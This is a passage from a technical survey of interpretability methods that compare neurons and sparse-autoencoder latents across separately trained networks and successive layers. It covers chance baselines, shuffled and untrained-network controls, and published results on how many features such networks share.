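The paper reports a mean Jaccard distance between matched neurons of 0.1696 with MinHash and 0.1560 with exact distances, but its tables of matched pairs average 0.180 and 0.183. The gap is too large for rounding, and MinHash gives the larger mean in the text but the smaller one in the tables. Perhaps the text and the tables come from different runs.

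The individual pairs are more informative than either average. In the exact table, 16 of the 32 pairs have distances below 0.1, and the closest pair has a distance of 0.005. Two pairs have distances of about 0.82 and together account for 28% of the total. The neurons in these two pairs seem to have been left over and matched only because the one-to-one rule requires every neuron to have a partner.

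MinHash and the exact calculation gave the same partner for 28 of the 32 neurons. The other four form two sets of two neurons that exchange partners. One of these swaps is between the two leftover pairs, where the choice of partner hardly matters.

Kutomanov concludes that a score of 0.1696, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means disjoint, indicates "a relatively high degree of functional similarity" between the layers. The paper reports no control with untrained networks, so we don't know what score two layers would get before training.

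### What random half-planes would score

We can estimate that score with some geometry. Suppose the points fill a disc, and each neuron's boundary is a straight line through the centre. Every neuron then fires on exactly half the disc. Let θ be the angle between the directions in which the two neurons' activations increase. The two half-discs share a wedge of angle π − θ and together cover an angle of π + θ, so

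$$J=\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi+\theta}.$$

At a right angle this gives 1/3, the chance level for neurons that fire half the time. Averaged over all angles, J is 0.39.

Now give each network 32 neurons with random directions. The angles between one neuron and the 32 in the other network are spread evenly between 0 and π, so the smallest is π/33 on average, or about 5.5 degrees. The nearest neuron therefore has a Jaccard index of about

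$$J=\frac{1-1/33}{1+1/33}=\frac{32}{34}\approx 0.94,$$

without any training. Very close pairs are common too. About five of the 1,024 pairs would have a distance below 0.01, so the closest pair in Kutomanov's table, at 0.005, isn't remarkable.

Kutomanov's one-to-one rule is stricter than picking the nearest neuron. Random directions cluster by chance, and where one network has more neurons than the other in some range of directions, the rule has to pair the extra neurons with more distant ones. A standard approximation for matching random points on a circle gives an average angle of about 20 degrees between paired neurons and a mean distance of roughly 0.19.

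| Neurons compared | Mean Jaccard distance |
|---|---|
| Two random directions | 0.61 |
| 32 random directions with 32 others, one-to-one | about 0.19 |
| Kutomanov's trained networks, one-to-one (exact table) | 0.18 |
| One random direction with the nearest of 32 | 0.06 |

The trained networks thus scored about the same as random half-planes would.

This calculation assumes a round sample, evenly spread weight directions and boundaries that pass through the centre. Kutomanov's sample was square, but the formula still gives the same results for the two untrained layers. Keras, the software Kutomanov used, sets all biases to zero by default, so the boundaries pass through the centre. It also draws each weight uniformly from a symmetric interval, so the directions of the weight vectors cluster towards the corners of a square just as the sample points do, and the two effects cancel.

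Training departs further from the calculation's assumptions, because the boundaries must move away from the centre to enclose the ellipse. Random half-planes with offsets as varied as the trained neurons' would probably match less well than those through the centre, so the trained networks may still be more alike than chance would make them. The calculation shows only that a distance of 0.17 isn't evidence of this. One could settle the question by running the same procedure on two freshly initialised networks, and on random half-planes with the trained neurons' offsets.

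High overlap also arises by chance more easily when neurons have only two inputs. The formula still holds for a round cloud of points with more inputs, but random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 512 inputs per neuron, the best of 2,048 random neurons would have an index of about 0.38, barely above the 1/3 expected for perpendicular directions. Real activations rarely form a round cloud, though. If they vary mainly along a few directions, unrelated neurons will overlap more than this, so measuring a control is safer than relying on the formula.

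### Shuffled inputs

In the most common control, one records the activations of both networks as usual, then shuffles the order of the inputs for the second network only and repeats the comparison. Neuron u's response to a picture of a zebra is now compared with neuron v's response to, say, a picture of a bridge. Each neuron still fires as often as before, but any remaining overlap is due to chance.

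Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain how to do this when the reported score comes from a search. They study measures that compare whole layers, and researchers often report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. The best of M unrelated scores tends to rise as M grows, roughly with √(log M) at most, so deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more layers to choose from. The shuffled comparison therefore has to include the search. After every shuffle, one recomputes all the scores and again takes the best. If one repeats this K times, the p-value is

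$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{K+1}.$$

This correction weakened a prominent earlier report that representations become more alike as models get larger, even between image and language models. The trend largely disappeared for measures of a layer's overall geometry, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

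*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows the same procedure and applies each shuffle to every layer of the second model at once. Similarly, when matching neurons, one should apply the same shuffle to every neuron in the network. This preserves the relationships among the network's own neurons, which affect how good the best matching can be. After each shuffle, one reruns the matching rule and records the score to be reported, such as the mean distance or the number of pairs above a threshold.

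Shuffling works better for testing a whole matching than for testing single pairs, because the smallest p-value that K shuffles can produce is 1/(K + 1). Twenty shuffles are enough to test one overall score at the 5% level, but testing a single pair at that level after correcting for 100 million pairs would take about two billion.

Neighbouring image positions and tokens from the same document aren't independent, so if we shuffle them individually, we underestimate how much scores vary by chance. Shuffling whole images or documents is safer.

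Kutomanov's networks illustrate the limits of this control. For neurons that fire half the time, shuffling gives a mean distance of about 0.66, even after choosing the best one-to-one pairing, and with 16,000 points this figure hardly varies. A distance of 0.18 would therefore be highly significant. But two untrained layers would also pass this test, because random half-planes overlap systematically. A significant result shows that the neurons respond to something in common in the inputs, but not that they learned to do so.

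### Untrained networks

The remedy is to apply the same procedure to networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks need a control of this kind, a system known to contain nothing of interest. Its title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

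Its own experiments concern *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, identified whether a film review was positive far more accurately than guessing would. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real model did not do significantly better than these at any layer.

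When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers outperformed copies of the network with random weights. The random copies score well because the input itself contains much of the information, and some of it survives random layers. Similarly, in matching, a random network will often respond similarly to similar pictures, and this alone can make the activation sets of neurons in two random networks overlap.

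Rerandomising only some layers tests whether those layers contribute to the match. One can also keep the trained weights but randomly rotate the layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did. If the rotated units match just as well as the original neurons, the match is not evidence about individual neurons.

When matching SAE latents, the autoencoder also needs a control. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* includes one by matching the latents of a randomly initialised autoencoder to the other model's trained latents.

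The Jaccard index complicates this control because its chance level depends on how often neurons fire. Untrained ReLU neurons often fire on about half of all inputs, whereas trained ones may fire on 1%, which gives chance levels of 0.33 and 0.005. If the best partners score 0.38 in untrained networks and 0.20 in trained ones, the trained neurons are much further above chance despite their lower score. Using each neuron's top 100 inputs, or adjusting the untrained neurons' thresholds until they fire as often as the trained ones, makes the two scores comparable. Correlation doesn't have this particular problem, since its chance level is zero at any firing frequency. Dravid and colleagues used correlation with both shuffled and untrained controls, and the next section gives their results.

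### Held-out inputs

A search favours pairs that overlap by chance in the sample, so one can choose the pairs on one set of inputs and score them on another. In the example with 10,000 neurons per network, an unrelated neuron's best partner shares three or four of its top 100 images. On 50,000 new images, the same two neurons would share an average of 0.2 top images. A real match would score about the same on both sets, apart from random variation.

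Any threshold that depends on the data, such as 20% of a neuron's maximum, should also come from the first set of inputs. The networks should not have been trained on the second set. Kutomanov's activation sets come mostly from training points, so the experiment can't show whether the matches would hold on other points.

Testing on fresh inputs removes matches that arose by chance in the original sample, but not systematic ones. Two random half-planes with nearly the same direction, for example, will overlap on any new sample of the square. This control can therefore complement untrained networks but can't replace them.

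### Neurons that fire equally often

The formula for the chance level assumes that a neuron is equally likely to fire on any input, but some photographs are full of objects and activate many neurons, while others show little but sky and activate few. Suppose 10% of the images are crowded, and two neurons each fire on a random tenth of the crowded images and on nothing else. Each fires on 1% of all images, so the formula gives a chance level of 0.005. But each fires on 10% of the crowded images, so their index is about 0.05. Shuffling across all the images would also give a chance level of 0.005, which would make the overlap look significant even though the neurons have nothing in common except that both fire only on crowded images.

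Other trained neurons are a better comparison here, because they tend to respond to the same general kinds of input. For a matched pair u and v, one scores u against other neurons in v's layer that fire about as often as v. If v scores 0.4, most of the overlap is specific to v when the others score around 0.05, but little of it is when they score around 0.35.

The firing frequencies have to be similar because the chance level depends heavily on them, as the first table shows, and a randomly chosen neuron may fire far more or less often than v. This matters most for sparse autoencoders, where some latents are used much more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that, in autoencoders with at least 4,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents typically account for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

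*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* uses mismatched pairs in a similar way. It selects one set of neurons from audio and another from text for each label, then checks whether audio and text sets overlap more when their labels match than when they differ. It tries every possible reordering of the text labels, up to 362,880 for nine labels, to see how large a gap could arise by chance. Neurons that respond to everything appear in many of the sets, so they raise the overlap for both matching and mismatched labels.

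A frequency-matched comparison can still overstate how well neuron v matches u. Because v was chosen as the best of thousands of candidates, its score is more likely to be inflated by luck than the scores of a few random neurons. Choosing v on one set of inputs and comparing it with the random neurons on a second set removes this bias.

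## What has matching shown about features shared by separately trained networks?

Separately trained networks share some neurons, but usually only a minority, and that fraction shrinks as the networks grow. Almost all the evidence comes from correlation. The few direct Jaccard results are for SAE latents, and the highest come from a method that aligns the networks before comparing them.

### Early comparisons of image classifiers

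Li and colleagues correlated units in the same layer of their image classifiers over the ImageNet validation images and paired each unit with the one it correlated with most in the other network. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, and the image patches that most strongly activated the best-matched units looked almost the same in both networks. All five convolutional layers had both close and poor matches, but on average the matches were closest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, while some rarer features appear in one network but not in another.

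The poor matches are harder to interpret than the close ones. A correlation of 0.3 over millions of image positions is too large to be a sampling accident, but two edge detectors with somewhat different orientations could plausibly reach it. Li and colleagues also tried to predict units from just a few units of the other network, and their results suggested that a unit without a close match may correspond to a small group of units.

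*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* tested groups of neurons more strictly, in networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. Two groups match if each can reproduce the other's neurons by linear combination. The algorithm finds the largest match by starting with both whole layers and removing any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce within the chosen error. Each removal leaves fewer neurons to combine, which can force further removals. By this measure, almost all convolutional layers had very little in common across networks.

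The criterion is strict, though. With a permitted error of ε, the combination must account for at least a share 1 − ε² of the neuron's squared activations. Even at ε = 0.5, that share is 75%, which requires a cosine of at least 0.87 between the neuron and its reconstruction, so a neuron whose best reconstruction has a cosine of 0.8 counts as unmatched.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objected that two networks can give identical outputs even when their hidden layers don't match at all. The note's example has two hidden neurons per network and two inputs, but its arithmetic is wrong. On the input (1, 1), one network outputs (0, 0) and the other (1, 1). The two networks also have a neuron in common, so there is a match.

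Two layers can share a direction even when their neurons match poorly. Suppose there are three inputs and every active neuron outputs 1. In one network, one neuron fires on input 1 and another fires on inputs 2 and 3. In the other network, one neuron fires on input 2 and another fires on inputs 1 and 3. Each network adds up its two neurons, so both output 1 on every input. No neuron in either network is a combination of the neurons in the other. The low match reflects a real difference in how the neurons divide the inputs, but the two layers share the only direction the output uses, which is the sum of the two neurons.

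Johnson also argued that two groups of neurons should count as equivalent if their activations span isomorphic spaces, meaning that a reversible linear map connects the spaces. This criterion is far too lenient, because any two spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, so two groups could count as equivalent even if their neurons respond to unrelated things.

The 2023 study *Rosetta Neurons* paired individual neurons across image models with different tasks, matching those that were mutual nearest neighbours by correlation. For language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated the neurons of five GPT-2 models with different starting weights over 100 million tokens. They classed only 1 to 5% of neurons as universal, which required a neuron's best correlations to be well above those it reached with a randomly rotated layer.

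### Larger models have more shared neurons but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues applied the Rosetta method to much larger models. They used language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. In each comparison, they ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, through two models of similar size from different families. To line up the tokens, they cut the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece.

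For vision, they compared image generators with recognition models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Both processed the same 50,000 generated images.

Researchers correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in another and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match. Matched neurons can be at very different depths. For example, a neuron in the first layer of a small Pythia model matches one in the tenth of the smallest GPT-2's twelve layers.

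The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of neurons x:

$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7.$$

The exponents fell in this range for both language and vision. Because α is below 1, the number of matches grows more slowly than the number of neurons, so the share of neurons with a match falls. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, and the share drops by about 60%.

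Model families differ in their training as well as their size. For a cleaner test, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in the random seed, at five sizes and several stages of training:

| Neurons per model | Matches before training | After 1,000 steps | After all 143,000 steps | Final share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 17% |
| 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 13% |
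| 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5% |

The final counts give an exponent of 0.68, and it had settled near this value by 25,000 steps. The two largest sizes had more matches after 1,000 steps than at the end of training. Perhaps both copies first learn the same simple regularities, such as how common each word is, and then diverge, but Dravid and colleagues don't test this.

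The column for untrained models, a control, shows few matches and no clear trend with model size. As a second control, the researchers shuffled the token positions of one trained model, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. They shuffled individual tokens rather than whole documents, but that choice could hardly explain a gap of thousands of matches.

These controls are essential because the rule sets no minimum correlation. Suppose the scores in an N × N table were independent random numbers. Each score would be the highest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2N − 1), so we would expect

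$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac{N}{2}$$

mutual nearest neighbours. Half of all neurons would have a match, far more than the 5% in the largest trained Pythia pair. The controls produced far fewer, presumably because a few neurons were the best partner of almost all the others. The count therefore depends on how widely the best partners are spread as well as on how well the neurons correspond. A minimum correlation would make it easier to interpret.

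The trend held under several changes to the procedure. Dravid and colleagues found more matches when they accepted pairs in which each neuron was among the other's top k partners, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. The trend also held when they counted only neurons that recurred in three model families.

Another check used two recognition models to compare the matches found with real images and with generated images. The generated images yielded 93% as many matches, and the Jaccard index between the two lists of matches (not between neurons' activation sets) was about 0.8. These figures imply that about 86% of the matches found with real images were also found with generated ones.

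The DINOv3 family of vision models didn't follow the trend at all. Its training adds a constraint that keeps the statistics of intermediate activations close to what they were earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons divide up the features.

### An explanation from limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues propose that the shared fraction shrinks because features compete for a limited number of neurons. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r<sup>−β</sup>, with β > 1. They also assume superposition, so most features have to share neurons.

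The *isolation* s<sub>r</sub> of a feature describes the neuron most devoted to it. It is the variance in that neuron's activation due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. The model assumes that a network with N neurons distributes isolation as well as it can:

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N.$$

Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a badly mixed feature is more worthwhile than purifying one that is already clean. The budget grows with N because the total variance of the activations does, and κ is a constant.

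At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This means that r<sup>−β</sup>/(1 + s<sub>r</sub>) is constant, so

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,$$

and features beyond the cut-off rank r₀ get none. For large networks, adding up the isolation gives a total of about r₀<sup>β</sup>/(β − 1). Setting this equal to the budget shows that r₀ grows in proportion to N<sup>1/β</sup>. The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows at the same rate.

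With β = 1.5, for example, eight times as many neurons give four times as many isolated features, so their share halves. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

Isolation affects matching because two networks are unlikely to mix the remaining features in the same way. If two neurons carry the same feature with isolation s and have otherwise unrelated mixtures, their correlation is

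$$\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The correlation is 0.9 when the isolation s is 9, but 0.5 when s is 1. The theory counts features with s above 1, and so a correlation above 0.5. The experiments accepted any mutual nearest neighbours, however weakly correlated, so the two counts are not quite the same.

The power law is weak evidence for this explanation because nobody has measured β separately, and any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β. Dravid and colleagues also reproduced the predicted growth in simulations, but they built the isolation that the theory predicts into the simulated neurons. The simulations confirm that mutual nearest neighbours pick out isolated features, but they do not show that training distributes capacity this way.

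A better test is whether the shared neurons become more selective in larger models while the rest do not. We would expect this from the example with β = 1.5, where the most important features become about eight times as isolated when the network grows eightfold, while most other features stay mixed.

For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how similar each neuron's outgoing weights were to the direction for every token in the vocabulary. They then computed the *excess kurtosis* of these similarities, which is high if a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others. Average kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. Larger models had more single-feature neurons among the shared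 ones and fewer among the others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which of ten new images would activate a neuron, where guessing gives 50%.

This result may be partly circular. A few very strong activations can dominate a correlation, so matching by correlation may favour selective neurons. The test on outgoing weights is less prone to this problem because it doesn't use activations.

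The shared neurons are also important for the model's predictions. In a Pythia model with 36,864 neurons, Dravid and colleagues set the 2,672 neurons shared with GPT-2 to zero. This made the model's text predictions much worse than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers did.

The larger the language model, the more its shared neurons responded to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One shared neuron, in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, responds to JavaScript. The researchers used its activation alone to pick out the JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. This gave an F1-score of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unshared neuron whose most strongly activating examples also looked like JavaScript. They had chosen the shared neuron because it responded strongly to JavaScript, so it may be more selective than most shared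 neurons.

### Two autoencoders trained on the same network

If polysemantic neurons are hard to match because each network mixes features differently, the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should match better. But two SAEs trained on the same network from different random weights don't learn the same set of latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Because both autoencoders read the same activations, the researchers could compare weights directly, without activation sets. Each latent has an *encoder* vector, which determines when it fires, and a *decoder* vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. They ran one-to-one assignment twice, once using the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors and once using that of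 the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best of 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would typically reach about 0.15. Matching each latent to its best partner, instead of a unique one, left the shared fraction almost unchanged.

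Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents have a clear meaning. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other autoencoder is only 0.10. So a latent can track a real property of the text and still be missing from another autoencoder trained on the same network.

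Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Position*, which urges researchers to make consistency a standard test for autoencoders. They also trained autoencoders with different seeds on Pythia-160M, but on another part of the network and with 16,384 latents. They matched decoder vectors one-to-one and reported an average cosine similarity of 0.80. For each type of autoencoder, they had chosen the settings that gave the highest consistency, so this figure shows what is achievable rather than typical.

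Their results depend strongly on how often a latent fires. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the few that fired on more than about 2.7% of tokens averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to recur, although the relationship wasn't steady across the whole range.

Song and colleagues tested whether latents with similar vectors also have similar meanings. They had a language model describe each latent, then rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with cosines near 0.1, although each average covers only 20 pairs.

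The two papers report different results about which autoencoders are most stable. *TopK* autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. An older design uses ReLU and a penalty on total activation, like the formula near the start. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with the older design on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues got their best results with TopK on Pythia-160M. The networks and settings differed, so these results don't show which design is more stable in general.

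Inconsistent latents don't necessarily mean that either autoencoder is wrong. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on an artificial dataset with 80 known features. The latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but latents from two autoencoders matched each other with an average of only 0.77. Because there are more latents than features, several latents can fit one feature about equally well, and different runs may learn different ones.

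If two autoencoders trained on one network share only 42% of their latents, a latent may lack a counterpart in another network even when that network has the feature. First comparing autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds gives a realistic upper reference point for how many latents should match between networks.

### Latents in different language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents are related to one another in similar ways in different models, even if the latents themselves differ. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases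 where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

Next, they listed the decoder vectors of the remaining latents in two tables, with partners in the same row, and compared the tables with *SVCCA* (singular value canonical correlation analysis). This method reduces each table to its main directions of variation, finds combinations of columns in one table that correlate with combinations in the other, and averages the highest correlations. A high score means that the two sets of latents are arranged similarly in space, apart from a linear transformation such as a rotation.

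Middle layers were the most similar. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. Groups of latents on one subject often scored well too. For 24 latents about emotions in two small Pythia models, the score was 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. Latents about countries scored 0.72 in the same models but 0.39 between two Gemma models. The difference between that 0.39 and the 0.17 for random pairs was not significant (p = 0.07).

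These scores describe the arrangement of the selected latents, not how well each pair matches. Lan and colleagues note that pairs with an average activation correlation of around 0.6 can still have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice, and its best partner could easily be a chance match. Requiring paired latents to share a keyword removes some of these chance matches, but it also limits the results to roughly the fifth of latents that were easiest to match.

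### Direct Jaccard results from a shared autoencoder

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) reports the highest Jaccard indices. It maps the activations of several language models into a common space. Each model has an *adapter*, a linear map that works with a small network shared by all the models to translate activations from the model's middle layer into this space. Training pulled activations for the same text together and pushed those for different texts apart, while requiring that the original activations remain recoverable.

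Kim and colleagues then trained a single TopK autoencoder on the common space, using activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at each position in a text. They later added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only an adapter for it.

Because all five models use the same list of latents, the researchers could compare which latents are active in each model at the same position. This amounts to comparing columns in the earlier tables of zeros and ones. Over 4,096 positions in new text, the average Jaccard index was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of models, including pairs with OLMo. Two sets of 32 latents with an index of 0.6 share 24 latents. Random sets would have an index of about 0.001, though pairs of positions with different text would be a fairer baseline.

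Kim and colleagues also give indices for two latents, 0.85 for one that responds to cardinal numbers and 0.82 for one that responds to nationalities. Presumably these measure how much the positions where the latent fires overlap between models. The two latents were picked as illustrations from 32,768, so we can't tell how typical they are. Both indices are far above the 0.23 to 0.41 that Nagaraj and colleagues found for their best matches, which came from separately trained autoencoders.

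With a shared autoencoder, latent 19,604 in one model corresponds to latent 19,604 in another by construction, because the same weights compute both. If the adapters sent two models' activations for each text to exactly the same point, every Jaccard index would be 1. The indices therefore measure how well the adapters align the models, which they were trained to do.

The result is still evidence about the models, because the adapters worked on held-out text and a mostly linear translation can't supply information that a model's activations don't contain. OLMo's scores are especially useful because the autoencoder wasn't trained on its activations. But Kim and colleagues included only models that passed a compatibility test. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to a Llama model and checked whether the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. Candidates succeeded either at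 least 90% of the time, which passed, or at most 5% of the time. The high overlaps are therefore evidence only about the models that passed.

Kim and colleagues mention two earlier methods, USAE and SPARC, that also learn one set of sparse concepts for several models. The same caution applies to overlaps within any such shared set.

### Why the answers differ

Three of these results involve Pythia-160M, and the share that found a counterpart ranges from 9% to 83%:

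| Study | What the researchers matched | Requirement | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dravid and colleagues | Neurons in two separately trained copies | Each is the other's best partner by correlation | 9% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Latents of two autoencoders on one copy | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Latents of two autoencoders on one copy | Cosine of decoder vectors above 0.58 | 83% |

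Much of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from their different thresholds for a match. A latent whose decoder vector has a cosine of 0.65 with its partner's counts as a match in the last row but not in the one above. The autoencoders also differed in size, settings and the part of the network they read, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. An average such as Song and colleagues' 0.80 doesn't show how many latents have no real counterpart.

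The gap between neurons and latents partly reflects the unit of comparison. If we rotated the activations of one of two identical networks, few neurons would still match, but an adapter like Kim and colleagues' could undo the rotation and recover almost everything. So two networks can have low overlap between neurons and high overlap in a common space. But we can't tell from the table how much better latents match than neurons, because the neurons came from two networks and the latents from one.

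The largest Pythia pair shared ten times as many neurons as the smallest, but the percentage shared was less than a third as high. Whether larger models have more in common therefore depends on whether we compare counts or percentages. Paulo and Belrose found that adding latents to an autoencoder lowers the overlap between seeds even when the network stays the same. Their autoencoders for Llama had four times as many latents as those for Pythia, so the drop in overlap from 42% to 30% can't be attributed to the larger language model alone.

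## What does overlap show about features in successive layers of one network?

Two layers of one network are easier to compare than two separate networks, because every input passes through both. In a transformer, the layers also share a set of coordinates. Each layer reads a running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it, so a feature written by one layer can remain through several more until a later layer changes it. But researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer, so the latents still need to be matched.

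The residual stream does change between layers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and applied it unchanged to other layers. The autoencoder left 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7 and 77% at layer 4. One latent fired on 6 to 38% of the first 40 tokens of a text at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6. Reusing one layer's autoencoder therefore can't replace matching features between layers.

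### Latents that persist, appear and disappear

Balcells and colleagues compared latents across all neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, about 6.6 billion pairs, using correlation, the Jaccard index and the two containments.

They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. For example, a latent for panic runs through layers 0 to 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 at each step. They set the threshold by judging whether the labels of random pairs near a trial value meant the same thing, then moving the value up or down accordingly.

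More than half of the latents disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers, while others appeared. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the network builds up features in early layers for later use and then drops them. These figures depend on a strict threshold, though. If a latent's best partner has a correlation of 0.94 with it, the latent counts as having disappeared and its partner may count as new.

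A latent can also seem to disappear because the next layer's autoencoder failed to learn its feature. The feature should then show up in what that autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but Balcells and colleagues found no sign of it there. They think such features may have split or merged instead. Their test would count merged features as gone, because it only required a latent to be active on less than 40% of the firings of each latent in the next layer. A latent absorbed into one that fires four times as often is active on at most 25% of that latent's firings, even if the later latent fires whenever the earlier one does.

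### What the scores look like

Here are more of the pairs that Balcells and colleagues list for the Jaccard index, with shortened labels:

| Jaccard index | Latent in one layer | Latent in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Types of crust | The Islamic State group |
| 0.12 | Crime and violence against particular groups | Criminal charges |
| 0.36 | Statistics and trends over time | Time and history |
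| 0.62 | Approval or disapproval | Thumbs, literal or metaphorical |
| 0.76 | Monitoring or paying attention | Instructions to pay attention |
| 0.98 | Questions or debates on particular topics | Doubt or uncertainty |

Even at a score of 0.12, the labels share a subject, so a low score can be a sign that two latents are related, although it's far too low to treat them as the same. The two latents in the last pair fire on almost exactly the same tokens, so at least one of their labels is probably incomplete.

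Balcells and colleagues used disagreements between the descriptions of matched latents to find mistakes in those descriptions. GPT-3.5 had described one latent as responding to padding or cushioning. It had described a latent in the next layer, whose correlation with the first was 0.99, as responding to flat objects. The first latent actually fired on the words "pad" and "pads".

They also linked latents in neighbouring layers whose Jaccard index exceeded 0.1 and searched the resulting graph for *communities*, groups with more links among themselves than expected by chance. One community was about important moments and another about the programming language C++. At this threshold, two latents that fire equally often need to share only 18% of their tokens to be linked, and latents several links apart may share none. A community is therefore better evidence of a common theme than of a single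 feature that persists across layers. One community in the correlation graph combined the names Allen and Adams.

### Combinations and specialisation

The two containments can show relations that a single Jaccard score doesn't. Balcells and colleagues looked for later latents with exactly two earlier partners that scored at least 0.999 on necessity (the share of the later latent's firings in which the earlier one also fires) or on sufficiency (the share of the earlier latent's firings in which the later one also fires).

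A layer-2 latent for Estonia had two such partners by necessity, one about places in the Baltic region and the other about place names, especially in Estonia, and people involved in legal matters. If each partner fires on 99.9% of the Estonia latent's tokens, both fire on at least 99.8% of them, which resembles a logical AND. A layer-2 latent for the word "currently" had two partners by sufficiency, both about current states. The "currently" latent almost always fires if either partner does, which resembles an OR.

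These scores test only one direction of each relation. High necessity means that the Estonia latent rarely fires without both partners, but the partners might often fire together without it. One can check the other direction by comparing the later latent's activation set with the intersection of the partners' sets for an AND, or with their union for an OR. Suppose the partners fire on 300 and 200 tokens and share 100, and the later latent fires on 90 of those 100 and on no other tokens. Its Jaccard index is 0.30 with one partner and 0.45 with the other, but 0.90 with their intersection.

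High necessity can also indicate specialisation. For example, a latent in layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent in layer 4 responds to it mainly in court cases. The Jaccard index can be low for such a pair, as it was for the dalmatian and dog neurons.

### Does the earlier latent cause the later one to fire?

Two latents could fire together because both respond to the same thing, without either affecting the other. To test whether the earlier latent affected the later one, Balcells and colleagues set the earlier latent to zero, left the rest of the layer's activations as they were, and measured how much the later latent's activation changed. For each measure, they divided the scores into ten ranges and sampled ten pairs of latents per range from each pair of layers.

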